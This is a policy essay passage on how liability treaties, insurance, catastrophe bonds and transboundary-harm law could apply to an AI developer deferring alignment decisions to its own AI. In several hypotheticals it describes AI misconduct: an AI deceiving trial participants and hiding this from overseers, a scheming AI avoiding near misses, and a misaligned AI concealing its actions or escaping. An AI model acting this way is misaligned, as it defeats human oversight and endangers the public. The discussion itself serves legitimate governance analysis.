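Nuclear liability treaties combine an operator's money with public funds. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the system under the 1960 Paris Convention and the Brussels Convention that supplements it. Victims claim against the reactor's operator, who is liable regardless of fault. Tran gives three layers of minimum cover: €700 million in private insurance, €500 million in national cover and €300 million backed by the member states together. The separate Vienna Convention of 1963 lets each state set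 its own ceiling.

This helps after a contained accident, because victims know whom to claim against and someone has already set the money aside. But until the late 1980s, people in a Vienna country had no automatic claim for an accident in a Paris country, and China is outside both systems. Property claims generally expire after ten years, and injury claims after thirty under a later protocol. A flaw that passed unnoticed through several generations of AI might not cause any damage until after those periods had ended.

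The three layers add up to €1.5 billion, which is less than 0.02% of a $10 trillion loss. Divided among everyone on Earth, it would come to about 19 cents each.

Governments accepted low liability limits partly because they wanted a nuclear industry. Tran explains that American companies were reluctant to invest in nuclear power until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which combined private insurance with a government guarantee. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) opposes using this law as a model for AI because limiting liability makes the public bear the risk of the worst accidents. He adds that regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. AI developers also don't seem to need a liability limit to persuade them to invest.

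### A global compensation scheme

Tran asks what a global scheme for AI could borrow from these arrangements. Tran deliberately doesn't design one, but suggests an effective scheme would probably combine liability without fault, pooled funds, rules about who pays and risk-sharing between countries.

One precedent for an AI compensation fund is the scheme that Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF set up for people injured by Covid-19 vaccines. Claimants didn't have to prove fault, and the scheme covered people in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. A similar fund for AI could help someone in Nairobi who had no realistic prospect of suing a company in California. Suing across borders is difficult even when only one person is harmed, partly because it can be hard to determine which country's courts and laws apply. An Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation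 after ChatGPT falsely implicated him in a bribery scandal, but the claim never went ahead.

Tran identifies several obstacles to a fund:

- Vaccines protect the public, while AI mostly earns money for private companies, so a fund backed by taxpayers could leave companies with the profits and the public with the losses.
- Countries would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident.
- The startup that deploys an AI may be unable to pay, and many companies may have contributed to the harm.
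- Rivalry between the United States and China makes any agreement harder.

Deciding who should pay seems less difficult for deferral than for AI in general, because the developer that trusted its AI made an identifiable decision and is probably rich. Tran also finds public funding easier to justify when a government is deeply involved in the activity or benefits from it directly. That would apply to a state that deferred to its own AI.

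A pooled fund could also make developers less careful. If ten developers contributed equally whatever their safety record, a careless one would pay for only a tenth of the damage it caused. Contributions could vary with risk, but then the fund would need a reliable estimate of the risk from each developer's AI.

### Damages for near misses

Weil proposes a way to charge companies for catastrophes they could never pay for afterwards. When an AI causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster, a court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' own losses, in an amount that reflects the disaster that could have happened.

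He imagines an AI running a clinical trial for a risky drug that deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the humans in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the AI carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, that would give each of them another $20 million.

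On these figures, the company pays for the larger risk only if a smaller accident reveals it. If one in ten equally dangerous deployments led to such a lawsuit, the company would expect to pay only $200 million for each $2 billion of risk. The award would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk. Weil accepts that his approach doesn't work well if near misses are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones, although he sees no strong reason to expect either. Scheming seems to me a good reason to expect near misses to be unlikely, since an AI that was biding its time might never cause one.

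A company's limited assets are again a problem if the possible disaster is extinction. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 0.2% chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of $160 trillion, and even a one-in-a-million chance is an expected loss of $80 billion. Damages on that scale might deter a company from taking the risk, but they would also give it a strong reason to conceal its near misses.

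American law would have to change before courts could award the punitive damages Weil proposes. Such damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award large multiples of the victims' losses. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the ordinary damages. He argues that state courts could change these rules and that legislation could do so faster.

Enforcing the awards abroad would be harder. Weil thinks a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, enforced each other's judgments would help a great deal but may not be feasible. The International Law Commission also advises that damages shouldn't punish, so a treaty based on its 2006 principles might exclude these awards, even though Weil wants them to make companies pay for risk. And his approach starts to fail if a government takes over AI development, which might happen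 before a state deferred to its AI.

Liability also doesn't cover the harm a developer causes by putting pressure on its competitors. In Weil's example, Meta releases a model that helps Chinese companies catch up, this pressures OpenAI to be less careful, and OpenAI then causes an accident. No court would plausibly hold Meta liable. A developer whose haste pushed a rival into deferring to its AI too early would also escape liability.

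Even if all this worked, the money would go to the trial participants, and everyone else who had faced the risk of catastrophe would get nothing. The proposal would therefore do more to make the developer cautious than to compensate outsiders.

### Insurance, bonds and a share of the benefits

Developers could also set money aside before they deferred. Weil would require them to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or enough capital to insure itself, couldn't deploy the model. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a summary of his proposal, he suggests the same requirement for training, which matters for deferral because an AI could do damage before it is released.

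Insurance depends on liability, because a company that doesn't have to pay for harm has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) make this point in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, commenting on a Californian report that had suggested insurance might be enough by itself. But Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability would duplicate existing cover and raise total insurance costs, which could leave the people it was meant to protect worse off. That seems less of a concern for people abroad who have no insurance of their own.

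Other countries could require a developer to carry insurance without waiting for its government to act. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that nearly all major oil-shipping facilities require tankers to have insurance to dock. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost access to insurance, they could no longer unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. A group of countries could similarly bar uninsured AI companies from selling their products there. The threat would be weaker against a state developing AI for its own use.

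*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) suggests catastrophe bonds for losses too large for ordinary insurers. Investors put up money in advance and receive interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. The money would be available even if the developer had gone bankrupt. The interest rate would also give a public estimate of the risk, though it would leave out extinction, because investors would have no reason to demand more interest for a risk that would kill them whether or not they held the bond.

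Insurance and bonds secure a payment after the harm, but extinction would leave no one to pay. People would have to be paid in advance for bearing the risk, which insurance and bonds don't do. US agencies' figures imply a payment of $100,000 per person for a 1% risk of death. At that rate, paying the 7.6 billion people outside a country with 5% of the world's population would cost $760 trillion, about six times the world's annual output. Poorer people might accept less, but even a tenth of that sum would be more than half a year's output.

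The payment would therefore have to come mostly from the AI's benefits. In the earlier example, the world gains 20 from deferral and would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If the added risk is 1.5%, the outsiders gain 12 but lose 14.25 in expectation, which leaves them 2.25 worse off. The actor is 7.25 better off and could make up the difference. If the added risk is 10%, the outsiders are 83 worse off, and the entire benefit of 20 wouldn't cover their loss. The actor can afford to compensate everyone only when deferral is good for the world overall, so an inability to pay would be a good reason not to defer.

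A developer could make a promise of compensation more credible by putting company shares into an independent trust for other countries before it defers to its AI. A catastrophe might make the shares worthless, so those countries would have reason to want some of the payment early, perhaps as cash or medicines.

### Payment without agreement

Suppose the man who burns leaves puts $50 through his neighbour's door before each bonfire. The $50 equals her expected loss, so on average the fires no longer cost her anything, and he bears the full cost of the risk. She might still object that she would have asked for $200, or that she doesn't want to gamble with her house at any price.

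Paying outsiders in advance would similarly deal with the economic part of their complaint, because the deferring actor would have to count their losses and compensate them, but it wouldn't give them a choice. A uniform payment of $100,000 for a 1% risk of death would please someone who would have accepted $50,000 but leave someone who wanted $1 million worse off by their own reckoning. As Nozick argued, negotiation is the best way to find out what people would charge. Paying each person the least they would accept also has the ugly consequence of making poor people the cheapest to endanger.

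A supporter of payment could compare it to governments taking land for roads without the owner's agreement, which many people accept if the owner gets a fair price. But the owner can usually challenge the price in court and vote against the government, while a developer that simply sent money abroad would set the price itself. Much of the objection would disappear if an independent body set the price and could stop the deferral when the developer didn't pay. Outsiders would then have some protection against the developer's judgment, and they would have a say if they helped run that body.

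For a contained incident, agreement after the event may be enough. The Soviet payment settled Canada's claim because Canada agreed to the sum, and by then it knew what the satellite had done. A government negotiating before a deferral would have to put a price on a risk that nobody can estimate reliably, on behalf of citizens who disagree about how much risk to accept. Some governments might also keep the money instead of passing it on to the citizens who bear the risk.

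## What the law on transboundary pollution would require

International law already has rules for states whose industry endangers people in other countries, and many apply before any harm occurs. They grew mostly out of disputes about smoke and rivers. Lawyers use the term "transboundary harm" for damage in one state caused by an activity in another. Nobody wrote the rules for AI, but they deal with a similar problem, in which one country gets most of the benefit of an activity and people elsewhere bear part of the risk.

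### The smelter at Trail

In the 1920s a Canadian company ran a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, about eleven miles from the US border. Roasting the ore gave off sulphur dioxide, which drifted down the Columbia River valley into Washington State and damaged crops and forests. The company increased its output in 1925 and 1926, and more of the gas crossed the border.

In 1931 a joint commission of the two countries recommended that Canada pay for the damage and that the smelter cut its fumes. The commission counted damage to property but not lost trade or professional income, according to a summary in a United Nations reprint. Canada agreed in a 1935 treaty to pay $350,000 for damage up to the start of 1932, and the two governments set up a tribunal to deal with the rest. The United States claimed about $2 million. In 1938 the tribunal awarded it $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937,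 according to InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law.

Lawyers mostly cite the tribunal's second award in the *Trail smelter case* (1941), published in Reports of International Arbitral Awards. The tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The rule applies only if the case is "of serious consequence" and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury.

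After a trial period that ran until 1940, the tribunal allowed the smelter to keep running but imposed a permanent operating regime. The company had to record the weather and the sulphur dioxide in the air with instruments, and keep emissions within limits that varied with the season, the time of day, the wind and the turbulence. The tribunal also provided for further compensation if the fumes still did damage.

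Canada was responsible for the smelter's pollution even though a private company ran it, and the same reasoning would apply to a state whose developer defers to its own AI. A regulator could also adapt the smelter's operating regime by letting a developer hand over a few alignment judgments at a time, and taking them back whenever monitoring was weak. However, the tribunal could set sensible limits because instruments detect sulphur dioxide and scorched fields show when a limit is too high, whereas no instrument measures misalignment. A trial period is also useful only if the failures during it are small.

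The standard of proof is a bigger obstacle. Someone in Jakarta who objects before a deferral has not yet been injured. Even if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the injury probably won't happen, so nobody could show by clear and convincing evidence that it will. The objector might be able to show a serious *risk* of injury, which is the test in later law.

The case is also a narrower precedent than its fame suggests. Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the treaty required the tribunal to apply US law and practice as well as international law (*Trail Smelter Arbitration (US v. Canada)*, 1941). A state that defers to its AI might not agree to arbitration or to having another country's law applied.

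### Lake Lanoux and the refusal of a veto

In the 1950s France planned to dam Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, to generate electricity. The dam would raise the lake's capacity from 17 million to 70 million cubic metres. The lake's water flowed into Spain, where farmers used it for irrigation. France would divert the water into another river and return an equal amount through a tunnel before the border. Spain insisted that France needed its agreement first, and the dispute went to arbitration.

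Spain's most interesting argument was that even if France returned every litre of water, Spain would depend on a French decision to keep doing so, and France could use this power to pressure Spain. This is very close to the philosophers' objection that a risk can be wrong because it puts people at someone else's mercy.

The arbitrators in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957) rejected the argument. They knew of no rule that stops a state from putting itself in a position to injure its neighbour seriously if it broke its promises. They observed that technology was giving states more and more ways to do this, and that states had not needed permission from those they might threaten. France had also promised to return the water, and the law doesn't presume bad faith.

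This precedent is unwelcome for outsiders, but it may not apply to a deferral. The tribunal could rely on France's assurance because France would control the sluice gates. A state that has fully deferred to its AI no longer controls it, so it can't give the same assurance. The tribunal also noted that nobody had clearly claimed the works would carry "an abnormal risk". The award therefore leaves open what would follow if a project did carry such a risk, as a several percent chance of global catastrophe surely would be.

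The arbitrators refused Spain a veto because it would let one state paralyse another by opposing a project for no good reason. They held that states must negotiate in good faith. A state could break this duty by walking out of talks without justification, causing abnormal delays, ignoring agreed procedures or systematically refusing to consider the other side's interests. France couldn't decide by itself that Spain would be unaffected, since a state that might suffer the effects is "the sole judge of its interests" and can insist on notification. But France could still choose its own scheme, provided it took reasonable account of Spain's interests.

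Spain got good terms without having a veto. France first offered only compensation, then offered to return some of the water, and by 1954 offered to return all of it. In 1955 it guaranteed at least 20 million cubic metres, and in 1956 it offered to time deliveries to suit Spanish farmers and keep a reserve for very dry years. Spain rejected every offer because it objected to any diversion. After the award, the two countries signed the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*, which requires the French electricity company to return as much water as it diverts.

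Consultation could win similar concessions from a developer, such as a delay or an independent test. But water is unusually easy to bargain over, because water from one river can replace water from another. France could replace all the water it took, whereas a developer or state that trusted its own AI would leave other countries with whatever risk remained after the concessions.

### A planned deferral under the 2001 articles

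In 2001 the International Law Commission turned these ideas into a general procedure. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm abroad. They put most of the duties on the "state of origin", where the activity takes place. Suppose a US developer planned to defer to its AI on alignment, and the United States followed the articles:

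| Step | Duty of the state of origin | What it would mean for a deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Approve the activity, or a major change to it, in advance | The developer would need a government permit |
| Risk assessment | Evaluate the possible harm to other states before deciding | Somebody would have to estimate the danger to people abroad |
| Notification | Send exposed states the assessment and wait up to six months for a reply | Nearly every government would receive the evidence |
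| Consultation | Discuss preventive measures in good faith if an exposed state asks | Other states could propose tests, delays or better containment |
| Balance of interests | Weigh the risk against the benefits and the means of prevention | The United States would have to take foreign losses into account |

A developer that already had permission to train AI would still need the state's authorisation for major changes. The commission's examples of such changes include the large-scale use of new technology in an existing activity. Letting an AI take over alignment judgments looks like a major change, and each new generation of AI might be one too. Requiring the state's approval for each of these changes is hard to reconcile with full deferral to AI. A state could try to comply by letting an AI issue the permits, but then the state would also be deferring to AI.

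The operator normally carries out the risk assessment. The commission expects the state to name an authority that will evaluate it and to accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. If the developer's AI had written the assessment, the government would be taking responsibility for one AI's opinion of another. The articles leave the assessment's contents to national law, but the commission points to a European treaty that lists them in more detail. Under that treaty, an assessment must describe reasonable alternatives, including doing nothing, and identify gaps in knowledge. An honest list of gaps would be useful for a deferral because it would have to include the possibility that ten reassuring studies all depend on one theory.

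The six-month wait would be much harder for a developer to accept. In Redwood Research's hopeful scenario, the first trusted AIs have a lead of perhaps a month over outside threats. A developer in that position would lose its lead about five months before the deadline for replies. It could avoid this by notifying other states early, before it knew which AI it would trust, but those states would then have less evidence for judging whether the AI was safe to trust.

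The commission bases the duty to warn partly on the Corfu Channel case of 1949, in which Albania failed to warn British warships about a minefield in its waters. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, said the duty rested on "elementary considerations of humanity". The duty falls on states, so it wouldn't have covered OpenAI's slow warning about the Medicare breach unless the US government knew about the breach.

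### Low probabilities, physical consequences and secrets

The articles' definition of risk fits a deferral well. It includes "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", and the commission considers the probability and size of the harm together. If a deferral had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000. The articles set no numerical threshold, but it would be odd to call this risk insignificant.

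Risk is also judged objectively, by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known. An activity can be risky even if the people in charge underestimate the danger or don't know about it. So a developer couldn't avoid the articles just because its AI had told it that the successor was safe.

A deferral less clearly meets the requirement that the harm come through the activity's "physical consequences". The commission added this phrase to exclude harm from economic policies, such as a change in interest rates. It also explained that the activity itself must have a physical quality and that the consequences must result from that quality. The articles cover a stockpile of weapons because it might explode by accident, but the possibility that someone will use the weapons in a war isn't enough.

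On a strict reading, the law would cover a data centre that might catch fire and spread smoke across a border, but not one whose software might escape. On a more generous reading, it would also cover an AI that might shut down foreign hospitals, because the consequences would be physical and the danger would come from the nature of the activity, as it does with an explosion. The generous reading fits the commission's purpose better, since the commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary and similar policies, and an AI that disables ventilators is very different. But a state that wanted to avoid these duties could reasonably argue for the strict reading.

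Secrecy could make the procedure much less useful. Article 14 of the *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Centre for International Law, 2001) lets a state withhold information that is vital to its national security or concerns industrial secrets or intellectual property, though the state must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much as it can. Evidence about a frontier AI could easily fall into all these categories. Anthropic has already redacted much of the evidence in an outside review it had agreed to, and a government would probably be at least as cautious with a foreign rival.

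If consultation fails, the state of origin may go ahead, but it must take the other states' interests into account. The International Law Commission accepted this because requiring the other states' agreement would give them a veto. If a dispute continues and the parties can't agree on how to settle it, any of them can demand an impartial fact-finding commission. Each side nominates a member, and those members choose a chair from a country outside the dispute. A state can't block the process by refusing to take part, because the UN Secretary-General can then appoint one person to act as the commission.

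Such a commission could give outsiders an independent view of the evidence for a deferral, which may be more useful to them than another round of talks. But the parties would only have to consider its findings in good faith, not follow them.

### Due diligence and private developers

The articles require a state to exercise due diligence, the care that can reasonably be expected of it, but not to guarantee that no harm will occur. The International Law Commission describes this as the care expected of "a good Government", one with laws and enough resources to monitor dangerous activities. The care must be proportionate to the danger, so very hazardous activities call for stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement. The standard also rises as knowledge improves, and a state has to keep up with new technology.

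When a private company runs the activity, the state has to adopt suitable regulations and apply them. The state is responsible if it fails to do this, but it isn't automatically responsible for everything the company does. In 1986, chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine, which flows into Germany. The Swiss government acknowledged that it had lacked due diligence by failing to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

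A government can't excuse itself by saying that its laws gave it no power to act. During the American Civil War, a private shipyard in England built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, and neutral Britain failed to stop it from leaving. Britain later argued that due diligence meant only the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that Britain had overlooked its duty to change its laws if they were too weak. In 1872 they ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million.

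By this standard, the US government would need the legal power to stop a developer from deferring to its own AI on alignment, officials who could evaluate the developer's evidence, and a way to find out what was happening inside the company. Relying on the developer's voluntary promises would be a weak defence if the danger was foreseeable. The case would be simpler if a state itself deferred to its AI, because the decision would be the state's own act.

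However, a state that had taken every reasonable precaution wouldn't have broken its duty if a scheming AI deceived everyone, and people abroad would have no complaint under this rule, however badly they suffered. It is also unclear what reasonable care means when nobody knows how to carry out an activity safely. It could mean that a state should do the best it can with existing methods. It could also mean that a good government would not allow the activity until better methods existed, a stricter standard that seems more suitable when the risk is an irreversible catastrophe.

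### Pulp Mills and the climate opinion

The International Court of Justice has made some of these duties firmer. In 2006 Argentina sued Uruguay for authorising two pulp mills on the river between them. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to notify a joint river commission before it approved such projects. In its 2010 Pulp Mills judgment, the court found that Uruguay had broken this duty. But Argentina hadn't proved that the one mill in operation was polluting the river unlawfully, and the court refused to order Uruguay to dismantle it. Argentina's only remedy was the court's declaration that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties.

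The judgment matters more for its statements on general international law. The court held that a state must assess the environmental impact of an industrial project that may do significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource, but it let each state decide what the assessment should contain. It also said that due diligence requires a state to be vigilant in enforcing its rules and monitoring private operators, as well as passing laws.

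The dispute also shows how slowly a court can act. Early in the case the court declined to halt construction, and the mill opened in 2007, more than two years before the judgment. If a court took four years to decide whether a state had wrongly allowed a developer to defer to its AI on alignment, it would probably rule several generations of AI too late.

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the request of the UN General Assembly. It confirmed that customary law, which binds states without a treaty, requires them to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. It called the standard of care for the climate "stringent". The court also said that a state can be responsible if it fails to regulate the emissions of private companies, and that a state can't escape responsibility just because many others contributed to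 the damage.

The opinion moves the law some way from pollution by smelters and in rivers towards dangers that reach everyone. Under it, a government owes duties that protect the environment of a farmer in Kenya even if she doesn't live downstream of its country. But the opinion isn't binding, and it concerns environmental harm. A state would owe compensation for a climate injury only if there was a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between its wrongful act and the injury. The judges could also draw on decades of measurements and on scientific reports that governments had approved line by line, while nothing similar exists for the risk of a failed deferral.

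### Attempts to extend the law to AI and software

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this duty partly on the precautionary principle, which in its best-known form holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. They regard it as a general principle of international law that now covers any threat to humanity's existence. They combine it with the human right to life, which requires states to protect people from threats as well as not to kill them. They conclude that states must regulate AI even though experts disagree about the probability of disaster.

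Human rights law has the advantage that the right to life doesn't depend on physical consequences crossing a border. A death counts whether a chemical or a computer program causes it. But human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or jurisdiction. The UN's Human Rights Committee has said that states must also regulate companies whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life abroad. That would help someone in Nairobi, but the committee's interpretations don't bind states, and the United States has long resisted applying these duties outside its territory.

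In *International Law for a Fragile World*, published in April 2026, Sayapin argues that existing law depends on identifying a decision and the actor who made it, while AI can cause harm through many interacting systems that nobody fully controls. He wants due diligence to become a continuous duty to look for risks and reduce them before harm occurs. States would have to require risk assessments for high-impact AI, share information and take part in joint oversight.

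Existing law fits the harm from a deferral better than it fits many other AI harms, because somebody decides to trust the AI. Continuous assessment would suit a process in which the AI keeps changing. But Sayapin mostly describes what the law should become, so a state that ignored his proposals wouldn't necessarily break current law.

Walton (2017), in *Duties Owed*, applies the law of transboundary harm to cyber attacks that are too small to count as a use of force. Her main example is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the US government attributed to North Korea. The attackers destroyed about 3,000 computers and 800 servers, but on the traditional view North Korea hadn't violated any clear rule of international law. Walton argues that North Korea could still be liable, because liability can arise from the harm itself without a finding that the state acted unlawfully. The harm must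 be more than a nuisance, and the causal link between the act and the damage must be close.

Unlike the 2001 articles, Walton's account doesn't require this link to be physical, which would remove one of the main obstacles to covering AI. Her proposal also depends less on proving carelessness, which would help the victims of a developer that had deceived itself. But she writes about state-sponsored attacks, and extending her proposal to an accident at a private company would be a considerable step. Liability also arises only after the damage, so it gives outsiders no say beforehand.

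### The case against applying these rules

A government that wanted to let a developer defer to its own AI on alignment could first point out that it never agreed to the 2001 articles. The UN General Assembly only "took note" of them, as Pemmaraju recalls, and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them. The drafters also disagreed about what should happen to a state that ignored the articles. An early proposal gave other states no right to act over a failure to notify or consult. A later version allowed other states to seek redress only if the failure led to harm. In the final version, the commission says a breach could make the state responsible but doesn't set out a penalty.

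This objection is stronger against the procedural details than against the basic duty. No general rule of law clearly obliges the United States to wait six months for replies. But it would be much harder to deny that states owe one another due diligence, since the International Court of Justice has repeatedly treated this duty as binding. The duty would still be hard to enforce, because neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so other countries usually couldn't sue them there without their consent.

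The legal status of precaution is also disputed, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact contours. In Pulp Mills, the court accepted that precaution might help to interpret the treaty but said that it didn't reverse the burden of proof. In the climate opinion, the court listed precaution among the considerations that guide states, but called it an "approach or principle", which avoided deciding whether it is a rule in its own right.

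The precautionary principle can also be used to argue for deferring to an AI. A developer might claim that deferring would lower the total risk by stopping a more dangerous rival. It could then argue that it has a duty to defer, because scientific uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The principle would still require the developer to show why a less dangerous option, such as an agreement with the rival, wouldn't work. But the principle can't settle which of two uncertain dangers is worse.

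The articles require the harm itself to be measurable by objective standards, and harm from software can be. Sayapin points to NotPetya, malware first aimed at Ukraine in 2017, which spread around the world and caused billions of dollars in damage. Critics can object that a deferral has no measurable emission like the smelter's sulphur dioxide, but this mainly makes it difficult to set a safe limit in advance or to notice that a developer has exceeded it.

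States also have no agreed estimate of the probability of disaster. Suppose the developer's government puts the risk at 0.01% and other states put it at 5%. For a catastrophe that would kill everyone, both estimates seem high enough to trigger the duties to assess, notify and consult. The disagreement matters more at the last step, when the state of origin has to weigh the risk against the benefits. It would be free to rely on its own estimate, and if it did so in good faith, the other states would have little further recourse.

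### How a failed deferral differs from pollution

The analogy with pollution works best for deciding who should do what before the danger arises. The developer has most of the information, its government has the power to regulate it, and people abroad have neither. They need a warning and a chance to respond for the same reasons as the farmers in Washington State or the Spanish Pyrenees did. The law also covers polluters who mean no harm, which matters here because a developer that defers to its own AI may sincerely want to protect everyone.

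Pollution is easier to govern in other respects. People can usually observe it, even if they argue about the source, whereas a misaligned AI might hide what it was doing. Pollution also tends to build up gradually, so the tribunal in the Trail Smelter case could study several growing seasons and adjust the emission limits. If a developer or state wrongly trusted its AI on alignment, the first clear sign might be the catastrophe itself.

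Some dangers that the law already covers resemble a deferral more than smoke does. The commission mentions a reservoir that an earthquake makes unsafe, and a dam can fail suddenly and kill many people. But a dam stays where it is, and its owners can drain the reservoir if they find a crack. One of Sayapin's examples, the gene drive, may be a closer comparison. It spreads an engineered trait quickly through a wild population. A state that authorised its release to get rid of malarial mosquitoes could permanently change ecosystems in other countries. But a gene drive doesn't try to avoid capture or design a more capable successor, as a misaligned AI might.

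The biggest difference is how much of the harm could be repaired. The commission prefers prevention to compensation because money often can't restore what an accident destroyed, and that reason applies much more strongly to deferring to an AI on alignment. Yet the commission lets the state of origin proceed after consultation, even if everyone it exposes to the risk objects. This compromise is reasonable for a pulp mill, because a court can still order changes if the mill damages the river, but it is much harder to defend for a decision that might leave no court to hear the case.

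## What nuclear testing shows about outsiders' objections

Governments exploded nuclear weapons in the open air from 1945 to 1980. The explosions produced fallout, radioactive material that drifts on the wind and falls with dust and rain, and some of it reached every part of the world. The testing states acted for their own security and rarely asked anyone abroad for permission. People abroad protested, measured the fallout, went to court and claimed compensation, so the tests are a good guide to what outsiders can expect when a powerful state decides a risk is worth taking.

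### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States set off a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in the Pacific. The designers expected the test, called Castle Bravo, to yield about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was 15 megatons, still the largest of any US nuclear test.

The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected the lighter form to feed the explosion and the heavier one to do almost nothing, but the heavier one reacted too. The forecast failed because it depended on this one mistaken assumption, not because anyone had tried to deceive.

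The commanders went ahead with the test even though weather briefings during the night had shown conditions getting worse. The wind carried the fallout east over inhabited atolls. On Rongelap, about 100 miles from the explosion, white ash fell on people who had received no warning. Many vomited, and over the following weeks they developed skin burns and lost hair. US forces evacuated them after about two days, and within a week American officials were organising a secret medical study of the radiation's effects on them. The islanders moved back in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared the remaining contamination. The atoll had no residents in 2021.

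The ash also fell on the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, a Japanese tuna boat with a crew of 23. The boat was outside the danger zone that the United States had told ships to avoid, but officials had drawn that zone for a much smaller explosion. The testers' error harmed fishermen as well as islanders. The whole crew got radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September.

The United States ran the Marshall Islands on behalf of the United Nations, so the islanders could at least complain to the UN's Trusteeship Council. In April 1954 a group of them asked it to have the nuclear tests stopped immediately. If the tests were absolutely necessary for the good of the whole world, they asked the United States to move people to safety first, teach them about radiation and set aside money for those it moved. Half of the council's members, including the United States, ran such territories.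 In July the council declined to call for an end to the tests but urged the United States to take precautions. More than 50 tests in the islands came after the petition. The *Statement of the Peoples of Bikini, Enewetak*, testimony on behalf of the islanders, puts the total at 67 tests between 1946 and 1958, with a combined yield of 108 megatons.

Japan, an ally with its own government, got a quicker response. In January 1955 the United States paid it $2 million for the injured crew and the damage to its fishing industry. The United States made the payment as a gift, without admitting legal liability, and Japan accepted it as a full settlement.

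The American public also had to wait for the facts. *Fall-Out* (1955), a Federation of American Scientists newsletter, reported that the first revelations came in February 1955, when the physicist Ralph Lapp published an article based on unclassified information. The US Atomic Energy Commission then released its own data on 15 February, 50 weeks after the test. The data showed that fallout had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so badly that anyone there might have died without prompt evacuation or shelter.

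### The legal dispute of 1955

Two articles in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1955 took opposite sides on whether the tests were lawful. Emanuel Margolis argued that they were unlawful because the United States interfered with every country's freedom of the high seas by warning ships away from a huge area. He also argued that the tests violated the UN Charter, rules against polluting international waters and air, and the agreement under which the United States held the islands. That agreement required it to protect the islanders' health and land.

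Earl Jowitt, a former head of the English judiciary, had raised a similar doubt in the House of Lords. According to *The Hydrogen Bomb Tests and the International Law of the Sea*, a 1955 editorial by the legal scholar Myres McDougal, Jowitt was satisfied that the Americans had taken every possible precaution. But the affected area was enormous, and he presumed that a state had "no right under international law" to warn off ships going about their lawful business.

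McDougal and Norbert Schlei defended the tests in "The Hydrogen Bomb Tests in Perspective: Lawful Measures for Security". They thought Margolis had mistaken the freedom of the seas for a fixed rule. They argued that, in practice, states claim special uses of the sea, other states accept or resist those claims, and the law permits the reasonable ones. For example, navies had long closed off areas for gunnery practice. In their view, the hydrogen bomb tests closed a remote area for a limited time and helped defend the United States and its allies against the Soviet Union.

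A standard of reasonableness has an obvious advantage over absolute freedom of the seas, which would forbid even gunnery practice. But judging whether a nuclear test is reasonable requires knowing what harm it does to other people. The government that wanted to test had most of that information and had kept it secret for nearly a year. It also decided for itself what its security required.

A state that wanted to defer to its own AI on alignment could use McDougal and Schlei's argument almost unchanged, saying that a dangerous rival made a small risk to others reasonable. But a several percent risk of extinction is much harder to call reasonable than closing part of the Pacific for a few weeks, a minor disruption that ends when the ships return. Even under the legal theory most favourable to the testers, a deferring state would have a good deal to prove.

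### Sakharov's estimate of the victims

The dispute over the sea soon mattered less than the fallout that was reaching everyone. In 1958 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, estimated how many people the tests would harm. Sakharov (1958), in *Radioactive Carbon from Nuclear Explosions and Nonthreshold Biological Effects*, concentrated on carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. It forms when neutrons from an explosion hit nitrogen in the air, living things absorb it like ordinary carbon, and half of it is still there after more than 5,000 years. His calculation for each megaton went as follows:

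| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Each person's exposure, added up over thousands of years | 0.00075 roentgens |
| Population | 30 billion people in the long run | 22.5 million person-roentgens |
| Hereditary disease | 1 case for every 10,000 person-roentgens | about 2,200 cases |
| Cancer and other effects | These triple the total | about 6,600 cases |
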